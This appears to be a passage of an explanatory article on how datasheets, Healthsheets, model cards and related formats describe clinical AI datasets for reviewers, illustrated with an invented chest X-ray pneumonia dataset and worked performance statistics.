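# Dataset documentation and model cards in clinical AI: what they tell reviewers about the data, and whether they change audits

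## Clinical datasets, the people who review them, and why they need documents

A clinical AI model is a program that takes in information about a patient, such as an X-ray or a series of blood results, and returns a prediction relevant to their care. Developers train the model rather than write its rules by hand. An algorithm works through thousands of past records, each paired with the right answer, and adjusts the model to match those answers as closely as it can. The finished model's behaviour therefore depends on whose records were used and on who or what supplied the answers.

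Many people have to judge a clinical AI model they did not build, and they rarely get to see the patient records behind it. Instead, they usually receive a documentation artifact, a structured document that accompanies a dataset or model and describes it for outsiders. The best-known types are the datasheet, a set of written answers to standard questions about a dataset, and the model card, a short structured report on a trained model. Both can serve as evidence in an audit, a structured examination of a model and its data that ends in findings. It is less clear how much auditors can learn about the data from these documents, or whether the documents change the results of audits.

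### From hospital archive to trained model

The Northfield dataset is an invented example with round numbers. A real dataset of the same sort is MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a collection of chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes it in detail.

Suppose a developer wants a model that flags pneumonia. Northfield, a large teaching hospital, and Eastbrook, a small community hospital, agree to supply images. Their staff query the archives for every adult who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2016 and 2021. This already excludes anyone whose only X-ray came from a family doctor's referral. The staff extract 40,000 images from 25,000 studies. A study is one X-ray examination, often with a frontal and a side view. The studies come from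 10,000 patients, 8,000 at Northfield and 2,000 at Eastbrook. The Boston team also started from emergency patients, at a single hospital, and ended with 377,110 images.

Next the staff remove names, dates and hospital numbers, and give each patient a random code to keep that patient's studies linked. X-rays are harder to de-identify because the machine often burns text into the image. Johnson and colleagues used software to find this text and black out suspected identifiers. Two people then checked each of 6,900 images and in the end found no identifying details left.

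Each record then needs a label, the answer attached to it, which here is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Paying radiologists to reread 40,000 images would cost too much, so the developer uses a program to extract the labels from the reports that radiologists filed at the time. The Boston team used two such programs, which classify each mention of a finding as positive, negative or uncertain.

The developer now splits the data into parts for training, tuning (choosing between versions of the model) and testing. It assigns 8,000 patients to training, 1,000 to tuning and 1,000 to testing, and keeps all of a patient's images in the same part. Otherwise, images of the same chest could appear in both training and testing. This would be leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process and makes measured performance too high. The developer picks test patients so that pneumonia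 is fairly common among them and keeps one study per patient. Three radiologists read each test study independently, and the majority verdict counts as the truth. After training and tuning, the developer runs the model on the test set once.

Researchers often call the part of the data used for tuning the "validation" set, as the Boston team does with its 500 randomly chosen patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies against this usage in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. In device regulation, validation means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of its intended use, which is nearly the opposite of tuning. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to the consultancy Innolitics.

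### What "data structure" covers

Data structure means how a dataset is made up, starting with the unit of record, which is what each entry represents. Northfield's developer could truthfully advertise the same dataset as 40,000 images, 25,000 studies or 10,000 patients. The Boston data has about 3.5 studies per patient on average, according to *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024). The training set has about 3.4 studies per patient, but the test set has 5,159 images and 3,269 studies from only 293 patients, or about 11 studies each.

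The sampling probably explains the gap. The team drew reports for a radiologist to check and then put every study of those patients into the test set, so patients with many reports were more likely to be selected. The team also sampled to cover every type of finding, and 98% of the test patients have at least one finding, compared with 68% in training. Someone who saw only the number of test images would think the test set sampled a much broader group of people than it does.

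Records are also grouped by site, the hospital or clinic they came from, and by subgroup. A subgroup is a part of the patient population, defined by age, sex, ethnicity, site or device, for which a developer reports results separately. Eastbrook's patients are a subgroup of the Northfield dataset. They may be older than the teaching hospital's patients, and their X-rays may come from a different make of machine.

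Missing values can be mistaken for answers. Suppose Eastbrook's clerks never asked about ethnicity. The field is then blank for a fifth of the patients, and no analysis by ethnicity can include them. Labels can be missing too. In the Boston training data, the programs marked pneumonia as positive in 6.9% of studies, negative in 10.6% and uncertain in 7.8%, and they disagreed on a further 0.6%. In the remaining studies, roughly three quarters of the total, the report did not mention pneumonia. A developer may decide to label these studies "no pneumonia". That is often reasonable, but the finished labels don't show that it was done.

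The reference standard is the method that a developer treats as the source of truth when making or checking labels. The FDA calls it the "best available representative truth" about a patient's condition and wants companies to describe its uncertainty. At Northfield, the training labels come from software that processed old reports, while the test labels come from three radiologists looking at images. A reader who knew only that the dataset "has pneumonia labels" would miss this difference. The Boston team checked the software against a radiologist's labels of 687 reports. This check measures how well the software extracted what the reports contained, but it cannot show whether the patients had pneumonia.

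Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it, including the query used to retrieve it, the text that was blacked out, and the labelling program and its version.

### Measuring performance

Here are the results of the Northfield test, arranged in the usual two-by-two layout.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the study | 180 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 260 |
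| Model does not flag it | 20 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the proportion of patients who have the disease, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease whom the test flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the proportion of patients without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 720 of 800, or 90%. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* defines all three from the same four counts. A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray needs the positive predictive value, which is the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease, here 180 of 260, or 69%.

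Sensitivity and specificity are generally stable for a given test, while predictive values move with prevalence, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. The relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In an outpatient clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia, 20 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The same model flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 who are well. Its positive predictive value drops to 18 of 116, or about 16%, so about five in six alarms are false.

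The 20% prevalence in the table results from the developer's choice of test patients. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes that prevalence in a study sample is often artificial in this way and may reflect budget, convenience or which patients were available. It even calls sensitivity and specificity unimportant for clinicians, because researchers measure them in such samples. That seems too strong, since a hospital needs both to calculate the predictive value at its own prevalence. But it can do this calculation only if it knows how the developer chose the test patients, and it should not expect even sensitivity to carry over if the test cases were unusually severe or easy to spot.

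Totals can also hide differences between subgroups. Of the 200 test patients with pneumonia, say 160 came from Northfield and 40 from Eastbrook. If the model detected 152 of the cases at Northfield and 28 at Eastbrook, its sensitivity was 95% at Northfield, the teaching hospital, and 70% at Eastbrook, the community hospital. The overall sensitivity of 90% is correct, but it would badly mislead Eastbrook about how well the model works on its patients.

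### Who reviews clinical AI, and what they can see

A reviewer is anyone who must judge a dataset or model from outside. Developers also examine their own work, and they see the most. The developer of the Northfield model, for example, can open any record it holds. However, a company that trains on someone else's dataset is partly an outsider. Users of the Boston collection get images, labels and the official split, but Johnson and colleagues did not release the test set publicly.

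Under the FDA draft, a company would name its clinical sites, give the collection period, explain how it handled missing data, describe who annotated the records and under what instructions, and report results by subgroup. It would also explain how it kept test data away from the people building the model. The agency says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and it suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Northfield's test would need justification because its patients came from the same two hospitals that supplied the training data. The agency mostly requests descriptions and justifications, so even a regulator with legal powers works largely from documents the company supplies, although it may ask for more.

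Hospital committees decide whether to buy a tool or switch it on. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published governance frameworks, recommends that these committees include data scientists, clinicians, ethical and legal experts and patients, and that the hospital evaluate whether the training data are representative. This can be difficult because many hospitals get their predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic record system, and the training data stay with the company. Interviews with potential users for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* raised questions for vendors, including what data had gone into the application and how the vendor had validated it. The proposed remedy was for vendors to document the sample size, gender distribution and ethnicity of the training data, and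 to describe the test set.

Outside researchers and journal referees generally have the least information. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counted 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA by December 2025. Manufacturers may never publish their internal validation studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no report of the study population's demographic characteristics for 95.5% of the devices it covered. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* could not consistently establish where the training data came from. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* relied on package inserts alone and had no raw study data to check their performance figures against.

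Such counts describe only the public record. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) stresses that what manufacturers submit, what FDA reviewers evaluate and what the public can read are three different bodies of information. Legal and confidentiality constraints keep much of a submission private, so a gap in a public summary does not show that the FDA never considered the matter.

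Commercial secrecy and patient privacy both keep the data closed. The Boston collection is about as open as hospital data get, but anyone who wants the original images and reports must complete a course in human subjects research and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients. Many hospitals would not share data even on those terms, so documents are the only evidence about the data that many reviewers will ever see. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers who cannot release clinical text should still release processing logs, aggregate statistics and digital fingerprints of each file, so that outsiders can inspect the process.

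### Where the documents came from

The datasheet takes its name and idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors depart from the ideal in different ways, and which departures matter depends on the circuit. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) argued in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in March 2018, that datasets need the same treatment because a small flaw in the data can affect a whole system, much as a faulty capacitor can. An overlapping group, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), proposed a companion document of one to two pages for the trained model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019.

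Neither group offered its document as proof. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant to verify a dataset's composition, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it. That is an awkward limit for a reviewer with nothing else to consult, and it makes the exact wording of the answers important. About the composition of the Northfield dataset, such a reviewer would ask:

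- What does one record stand for, and how many patients are behind the total?
- Which sites and years do the records come from, and what made a patient eligible?
- How many patients from each subgroup are in the training data, and how many in the test data?
- Which values are missing, for whom, and why?
- Did the split keep each patient, or each site, in a single part?

About its labels, the questions would be:

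- Who or what produced the labels, and from what material?
- What happened to uncertain cases, disagreements and findings that nobody mentioned?
- What was the reference standard, and was it the same in training and testing?
- How often are the labels wrong, and how did anyone find out?

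## What dataset documentation contains, and how health versions differ

The datasheet by Gebru and colleagues has seven parts that follow the life of a dataset. The final version has 56 questions, according to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and then answer each part when they reach that stage. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped that answering the questions would make creators think about what they were doing. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

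The first part, motivation, explains why the creators built the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. Composition describes what the dataset contains. Collection covers how the creators obtained each record, over what period and with what instruments, and how they drew the sample. It also covers who did the work, what they were paid, and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. If the data concern people, the creators also explain whether those people knew about the collection, agreed to it and could later withdraw. A short part on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling comes next.

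The last three parts concern what happens to the finished dataset. The part on uses lists past uses of the data, uses to avoid, and anything in the composition or labelling that could lead to unfair treatment of a group. The part on distribution states who will receive the data and under what licence. The part on maintenance names a contact, links to any list of known errors, and explains whether the creators will correct the data and keep old versions available. A reviewer may need an old version to see the data an older model was trained on.

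The datasheet questions took about a year to settle. Gebru and colleagues tried them on two datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which an early draft grouped in a separate section, so the later version spreads them across the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones. A reviewer can learn from a datasheet for hospital records whether patients consented, but must work out separately whether the law required consent.

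### Useful and useless answers

Reviewers of clinical data will find most of what they need in the composition and labelling parts. The table paraphrases the main questions and gives two possible answers to each for the invented Northfield dataset.

| Question | Useful answer | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does each record represent, and how many are there of each type? | 40,000 images from 25,000 studies of 10,000 patients | 40,000 chest X-rays |
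| Is this everything or a sample? If a sample, of what, and how representative? | All adults with a chest X-ray in two emergency departments, 2016–2021. People whose only X-ray came through a family doctor are absent | A large and diverse sample |
| Is anything missing from individual records, and why? | Ethnicity is blank for a fifth of patients, all at Eastbrook, where clerks did not ask | Some fields are incomplete |
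| Are the links between records explicit? | A random code links all of a patient's studies | All records come from hospital patients |
| Are there recommended splits, and what is the reasoning? | 8,000 patients for training, 1,000 for tuning, 1,000 for testing. No patient is in two parts | 80/10/10 |
| Which subpopulations does the dataset identify, how, and in what proportions? | Age and sex from registration records, with counts for each hospital | Men and women of all ages |
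| Does each record have a label? | Each study is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Studies whose report never mentions pneumonia count as "no pneumonia" | Yes, pneumonia |
| What cleaning or labelling did the creators do? | In training data, a program extracted labels from old reports. In test data, three radiologists read each study and the majority decided | Labels come from radiologists |
| Did they keep the raw data, and is the software available? | Both hospitals hold the original reports. The program and its version number are public | Available on request |

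All of the useless answers could be true. "80/10/10" is the most misleading, because a creator who split the data by image, and so put the same patients in both training and testing, could write the same thing. "Labels come from radiologists" is accurate in a sense, since radiologists wrote the old reports, but it omits the program that interpreted them.

Other composition questions cover errors and duplicates, reliance on outside resources, confidential material, and whether someone could identify individuals from the data. Labelling gets much less attention. The section on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling has only three substantive questions. Elsewhere, a composition question covers whether labels exist, and a collection question covers whether anyone checked data that the creators inferred from other data. Creators may
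 volunteer how many people labelled each record, how often those people agreed, and which definition of the disease they used, but they do not have to.

### Healthsheet

*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the datasheet for health data. The Google team wrote a first version from the research literature and showed it to 21 experts in interviews lasting from half an hour to three hours. Seven had clinical expertise, six worked on machine learning for health, and the others included specialists in law, privacy and bioethics.

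Interviewees complained most often that descriptions of existing health datasets were scattered or missing, that nobody explained how the labels were produced, and that it was unclear who had been eligible. One interviewee called label generation "often the most difficult aspect" to understand, and named chest X-rays as a particular problem. Another asked whether "heart attack" in a dataset meant a blood test result or a set of symptoms, since the choice of definition can leave out women and ethnic minorities. Clinicians worried mainly about devices, sites and eligibility, while machine learning researchers raised composition and versions.

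The resulting Healthsheet has 83 questions in 11 parts, by Heinke and colleagues' count. Many of the additions to the original datasheet concern the dataset's composition. In hospital data, a patient can have several admissions and an admission can include several scans, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged that the original datasheet did not capture this hierarchy. In a Healthsheet, creators give the number of patients as well as records. They explain why they recorded each demographic category and whether the patient or someone else chose it. They also name the models of scanner or phone that produced the data.

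Creators also describe how they recruited people, in which languages, and whether someone with a disability could take part. Two of the team's test datasets concerned multiple sclerosis. The disease can cause tremor, so a study that collects data through a phone app may lose the patients whose hands are most affected. Another new question is whether healthy patients were recorded on one device and ill patients on another. If so, a model could score well by recognising the device rather than the illness.

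Health datasets often grow after release, and other researchers add labels and share the results. A Healthsheet therefore states which version it describes, what changed since the previous version, and why.

The labelling part changed most. Creators first state whether a label is a gold standard, such as a biopsy, or a proxy, meaning a stand-in computed from other data, and what proportion of the records have a gold standard. For a proxy, they give the definition they chose (acute kidney injury, for example, has several) and the fields they used to compute it. For labels that people assigned, they report:

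- how many people did the labelling, who they were and what guidelines they followed
- how many of them labelled each record, and how often they agreed
- what happened when they disagreed, and whether the dataset keeps every label or only a summary such as the majority vote
- how long each record took, and what the labellers earned

Northfield's creators could not fill in this part honestly without revealing that the training labels are proxies.

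Interviewees disagreed about a draft question on the demographic make-up of the research team. Most wanted to keep it, partly because a team's make-up may affect which diseases get studied. Four would have prioritized other matters, such as the patients, the labels and the team's expertise. One interviewee objected that a cystic fibrosis dataset is still a cystic fibrosis dataset no matter who compiled it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues kept the question and added one on expertise.

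All the interviewees said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them, but they were talking to the people who designed the form, which may have made them more favorable. They were less sure why anyone would fill one in. Several pointed out that researchers get no credit for documentation, and one suggested that the creator of an odd dataset might prefer to hide its peculiarities.

#### Three datasets put to the test

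Rostamzadeh and colleagues then tried to complete the form for three public datasets they had not created. MIMIC-III holds intensive care records from the same Boston hospital as the chest X-rays of Johnson and colleagues. MSOAC holds data from clinical trials in multiple sclerosis. Floodlight holds data from a smartphone app for people with multiple sclerosis and grows as they use the app.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues had to piece together the Healthsheet answers from official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. Only MIMIC-III came with summary statistics. For Floodlight, they could only assume that the drug company Roche had paid. How each field had been acquired was among the hardest things to find out, and they never did for some fields of MIMIC-III. Only the creators knew why a dataset was really built. The researchers concluded that a dataset's owners should confirm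 every answer on its Healthsheet.

The completed sheet published for MIMIC-III contains both good and bad answers. It gives the number of patients (46,520) and the year the hospital changed its record system (2008), which a researcher would need to know before comparing earlier patients with later ones. It also includes a warning that laboratory results appear twice, because the hospital copies them into the patient's chart, so a careless count would double the number of tests.

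Other answers are much weaker. The one about links between records only repeats that all the patients stayed in intensive care. The one about subgroups gives 70.89% white and 14.04% "other", but not who assigned these categories. The answer about excluded records is specific and has a reference, but it describes the eligibility rules of a separate study of patients coming off ventilators, which used the later MIMIC-IV, not MIMIC-III. The labelling part is blank because MIMIC-III has no labels of its own, so the published example doesn't show how the most important new questions work in practice.

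### Three formats with other aims

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a short overview of a dataset's "ingredients", like the panel on a food packet. A reader checking whether a dataset suits one purpose may prefer this to 83 answers. The prototype had seven modules and described ProPublica's database of payments from drug companies to doctors.

People who tried the label pointed out that no single version can suit everyone, because a flaw that rules out one use of a dataset may be harmless in another. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, therefore rebuilt it as an interactive web page. A user selects an intended use and a type of prediction, and the page displays alerts for that combination, coloured to show whether a remedy is known. For example, a user planning a pneumonia model for outpatient clinics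 could get an alert that all of Northfield's patients came from emergency departments, while a user planning one for emergency departments would not. A separate pane has answers to general questions, many of which come straight from the datasheet. When they wrote the paper, the team was preparing labels for two collections of melanoma images with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York.

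This approach depends on the label's makers foreseeing the relevant uses, and Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss some. Their team also needed access to the data, which rules out most commercial clinical datasets unless the owner cooperates. But according to Heinke and colleagues, the label is the only one of these formats that records who wrote the documentation, how well they knew the dataset and whom they consulted. That information would have been useful on the MIMIC-III sheet.

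Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) designed *Data Cards* for readers who may never open the dataset, including reviewers. Over two years they worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to produce 22 cards. Each card has short summaries arranged in blocks, with more detail from left to right. The common template covers 31 aspects of a dataset so that readers can compare cards. Participants in their studies considered "known unknowns" as important as known facts. If a card has no breakdown by ethnicity, for example, readers want to know whether the company is withholding the figures or never collected them. Data Cards also include more about the values themselves than the other formats do, such as statistics for each field and the treatment of outliers.

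Pushkarna and colleagues also asked 30 experts at the company for examples of good and bad documentation. The experts quickly gave bad examples but could not name an exemplary one.

Ben Hutchinson and colleagues, also at Google, based their format on software engineering practice, where teams document each stage of a product's development. The format has no official name, and Heinke and colleagues call it Accountability Documentation. Its three documents cover the stages of building a dataset. It is the only one of the five formats to cover the cost of collecting the data, the ethical impact of the data and their collection, and details of related datasets. This probably makes it more useful inside an organisation, where someone has to approve each stage, than to an outsider with little time to judge the finished dataset.

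### STANDING Together

These five formats differ partly because nobody had agreed on what a health dataset should disclose. STANDING Together, an international programme that began in December 2021, sought that agreement. According to *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), the team reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items. It then ran a Delphi study, in which participants vote and comment on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds.

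The first round had 194 participants from 25 countries, the second had 106, and the third, which dealt with one late proposal, had 71. The team would have dropped any item that at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude, but none reached that threshold. Most of the selection happened at a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023, where 26 people discussed every item and an item needed 70% of the votes to stay. They removed three items and added one. In total, participants considered 32 candidate items and adopted 29.

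The online vote had a low threshold, since an item would have been kept even if voters were evenly split on it. The result is good evidence of what a broad group of clinicians, data scientists, regulators and patients think creators should disclose, but not of whether disclosure leads to better models.

Eighteen of the 29 recommendations concern documentation, and the other 11 are for data users. Creators can choose any structure for the document, though the programme suggests datasheets or Healthsheets. The recommendations call for creators to admit more than most formats do.

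Creators should summarise which groups are in the dataset, explain how they chose the categories, and say which groups are missing and why. They should state whether patients reported their own attributes, whether anyone merged categories, and what proportion of entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". They should also point out groups at risk of worse health outcomes for social reasons. If detailed attributes could identify people or put them in danger, creators should publish totals instead of individual entries.

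Dataset creators should report how much data is missing, explain why, say whether some groups have more gaps than others, and describe any imputation (filling gaps with estimated values). For instance, patients who cannot afford to travel to appointments will have thinner records, so a model could have less information about poor patients even if the dataset includes many of them.

Dataset creators should explain who decided which labels to include, what to call them and how to produce them. They should also identify labels with a high risk of bias, such as those that depend on individual discretion or a proxy. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past spending on a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A datasheet could accurately describe that label as "annual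 cost of care" without alerting readers to the bias.

Creators should also report limitations they merely expect, and should disclose when in doubt. Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat missing information about limitations as a limitation itself.

Bahiru, Tebibu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, devised a scorecard for datasheets and tried it on four datasets, including MIMIC-IV. Each answer scores 1, 0 or −1. A dataset with no identifiable subpopulations scores 1, and one that identifies them without anonymising them scores −1. Creators who report missing information in some records get −1, but those who are unclear about whether anything is missing get 0. These scores may make sense as a measure of privacy and tidiness, but they are backwards for a clinical reviewer, who needs subgroups to be identified to see whether a model fails for one of them. The scorecard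 also rates an honest account of gaps lower than an unclear one. MIMIC-IV received 0.85 for composition, which is in the top band, but that score does not show that its patients resemble the reviewer's own.

### How the five formats compare, and who uses them

Heinke and colleagues compared all five formats with STANDING Together in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026, after circulating a preprint in November 2025. Their comparison left out model cards and machine-readable formats. They had chosen a Healthsheet while building AI-READI, a large diabetes dataset, without knowing much about the alternatives.

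The formats cover similar information in different words, so the team broke every question into single pieces of information, such as "details about the funding of the dataset". Six annotators each took one of the five formats or the STANDING Together recommendations, then settled disagreements as a group. A program flagged pairs of descriptions with similar meanings so the team could merge duplicates.

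This produced 138 distinct pieces of information, of which 76 appear in only one format.

| Format | Pieces of information | Found in no other format |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 |
| Accountability Documentation | 49 | 21 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 |
| Data Card | 53 | 28 |

The Healthsheet includes 98% of the datasheet, so someone documenting health data gains very little by using the datasheet instead, except a shorter form.

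The STANDING Together recommendations cover 51 pieces of information. Of the five documentation formats, the Healthsheet includes the most of these, 29 (57%), and the Data Card the fewest, 16 (31%). Thirteen are missing from all five formats. These include competing interests among the creators, attempts to reduce bias, and bias that the labelling process may have introduced.

These figures depend on how the annotators divided up the questions, as Heinke and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the Healthsheet lacks a question about labelling bias but covers a closely related topic, subjective judgements that could make labels inconsistent. The count also gives every piece of information the same weight, although a reviewer would surely rather know how often the labellers agreed than who funded the dataset. Data Cards are easy to extend, so a particular card may contain much more than the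 template.

#### Uptake

To find out whether anyone uses the formats, the team checked papers that cite them, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for their typical questions, and followed up other leads. They found 3,077 resources and screened 919 by hand. These yielded 260 completed documents for 254 datasets of all kinds. The breakdown by format was 176 datasheets, 55 Data Cards, 24 Nutrition Labels, two Healthsheets and no Accountability Documentation, which adds up to only 257.

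Only 18 of the documents described health datasets: 11 datasheets, four Nutrition Labels, two Healthsheets and one Data Card. Researchers cite the datasheet far more often than they write one. Of the 1,332 citing articles the team could analyse, 64 (less than 5%) contained or mentioned an actual datasheet.

The true number is certainly higher. The searches date from March to September 2024 and could not find documents that companies and hospitals keep private. They also counted only the five named formats. That excludes, for example, the article by Johnson and colleagues on the Boston chest X-rays, which answers many of the datasheet's questions. Still, a reviewer who asks for a Healthsheet today will probably find that the developer has never written one.

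Heinke and colleagues list four obstacles to adopting dataset documentation: a lack of rewards, the work involved, guidance that nobody enforces, and a research culture that values publications over documentation. The Healthsheet for AI-READI took more than 15 people over two months. The list is plausible, but it rests mostly on the researchers' own experience. In *From Reflection to Repair*, a February 2026 review of documentation tools, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues note that little is known about what hinders adoption.

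#### What makers and users think

The team also surveyed 29 people between July and September 2024. Five produced health datasets, 14 used them to develop AI, and ten did both. Each received the template for one randomly chosen format and could then go on to others.

Producers submitted 24 ratings of how hard the formats would be to complete, of which ten were neutral and six were "difficult". The datasheet did best, with three of five raters calling it easy or very easy, while none of the four people who rated Accountability Documentation did so. Users called a format useful or very useful for responsible AI development in 37 of 45 ratings (82%), including every rating of the Healthsheet.

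Each format received only four to 11 ratings, too few to rank the formats. The team recruited partly through its own projects and professional contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about documentation. More importantly, participants judged blank templates, so they rated how useful the answers would be if somebody supplied them. They might have given lower ratings to a completed sheet full of "information could not be found".

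Participants also said that several formats lacked information on bias, demographics and the reasons for missing data, which fits the comparison with STANDING Together. Those who reviewed the datasheet wanted information about sampling, ethics approval and consent, although Gebru and colleagues include questions on all three. Perhaps they wanted more detail, or overlooked the questions in a long form. If experts evaluating the template can overlook a question, a busy hospital committee could easily overlook the answer in a completed datasheet.

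Heinke and colleagues recommend a single standard for health data, guidelines from funders and journals, and software to reduce the work. Using software conflicts with Gebru and colleagues' view that creators should write datasheets by hand. Software can reliably count patients and blank fields, but it cannot determine why Eastbrook's clerks never asked about ethnicity, so it makes sense to leave the explanations to people. Asking for less information would also save effort, and *Biomedical data manifest* (2026) proposes a lightweight format for biomedical datasets in shared repositories.

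For now, a reviewer has to know which questions a document leaves out. The table lists questions on which the formats differ. Its entries for the five formats come from Heinke and colleagues' coding, and those for STANDING Together come from the text of the recommendations.

| Question | Datasheet | Healthsheet | Nutrition Label | Data Card | Accountability Documentation | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
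| How many people do the records represent? | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| What were the study's inclusion criteria? | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly, through sampling and exclusions |
| In which countries did collection take place? | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| What are the detailed statistics for each field? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| How great is the risk of identifying individuals? | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
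| Who wrote the documentation, and how well did they know the data? | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| What is the ethical impact of the data and their collection? | No | No | No | No | Yes | Only if someone has already assessed it |
| Do the creators have competing interests? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| What did the creators do to reduce bias? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Could the labelling have introduced bias? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

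## What model cards say about the data behind a model

The formats described so far document datasets, but a hospital considering a pneumonia model may receive only a model card or something similar. That document is one or two pages long and has a few lines about the data. From those lines, the hospital has to work out whose records the developer used and how well the model performs for each group of patients.

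### The nine parts of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divide the card into nine parts, which developers can adapt to their model. The table pairs each part with a possible entry for the invented Northfield model.

| Part | What the developer reports | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, and a contact | Version 1, a neural network for chest X-rays |
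| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Flagging pneumonia in emergency departments. Not for children |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex, ethnicity, hospital, make of X-ray machine |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, the threshold for a positive result, and the method of estimating uncertainty | Sensitivity and specificity, with 95% intervals |
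| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing | 1,000 studies, one per patient, chosen so that 20% show pneumonia |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise a minimum | 8,000 adults from the same two hospitals |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Sensitivity of 95% at Northfield and 70% at Eastbrook |
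| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and attempts to reduce them | A missed pneumonia could delay treatment |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups absent from the test data | No patients whose only X-ray came through a family doctor |

The "factors" section of a model card first lists everything the developers expect to affect performance, such as the patient's age, the instrument that produced the image or the conditions of use. It then lists the factors for which they report results and explains any difference between the two lists, which can be the most informative part of the card. In an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, Mitchell and colleagues named gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. They reported results only for gender and age group, because no public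 dataset of smiles had the other information. Even the gender and age labels were guesses by annotators, who looked at each face and chose male or female and young or old.

At Northfield, ethnicity would be on the first list because it may well affect performance, but it would be mostly missing from the second because the field is blank for every Eastbrook patient.

The preprocessing entry under "evaluation data" is short but important. A developer who dropped unreadable X-rays before the test will report better performance than a hospital will see if it has to use every image its machine produces. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to include test data that anyone can obtain, so that outsiders can repeat the test, but clinical developers can rarely do that. A more realistic suggestion is to use two test sets, one that resembles the expected patients and another with patients for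 whom the model may be less accurate.

For the quantitative analyses, developers break results down by each factor and then by combinations of factors. The smile detector missed smiles at a higher rate for men as a whole, and it gave far more false alarms for older men than for any other group. Separate results for men and for older people could have hidden the second problem.

### Reading a result for a small subgroup

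Combining factors also makes each group smaller. Suppose another developer reports that a pneumonia model detected 360 of 400 cases overall, but only 16 of 20 among patients aged 85 or over. Sensitivity appears lower for the oldest patients, at 80% compared with 90% overall, but detecting two more of their cases would have raised it to 90%.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval suits small groups. For a proportion p among n patients, with z = 1.96:

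centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 16 of 20, p is 0.8 and n is 20. The interval is centred at 0.752 with a half-width of 0.168, so it runs from 0.58 to 0.92.

| Patients with pneumonia | Cases detected | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 360 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Aged 85 or over | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
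| Under 85 | 344 of 380 | 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

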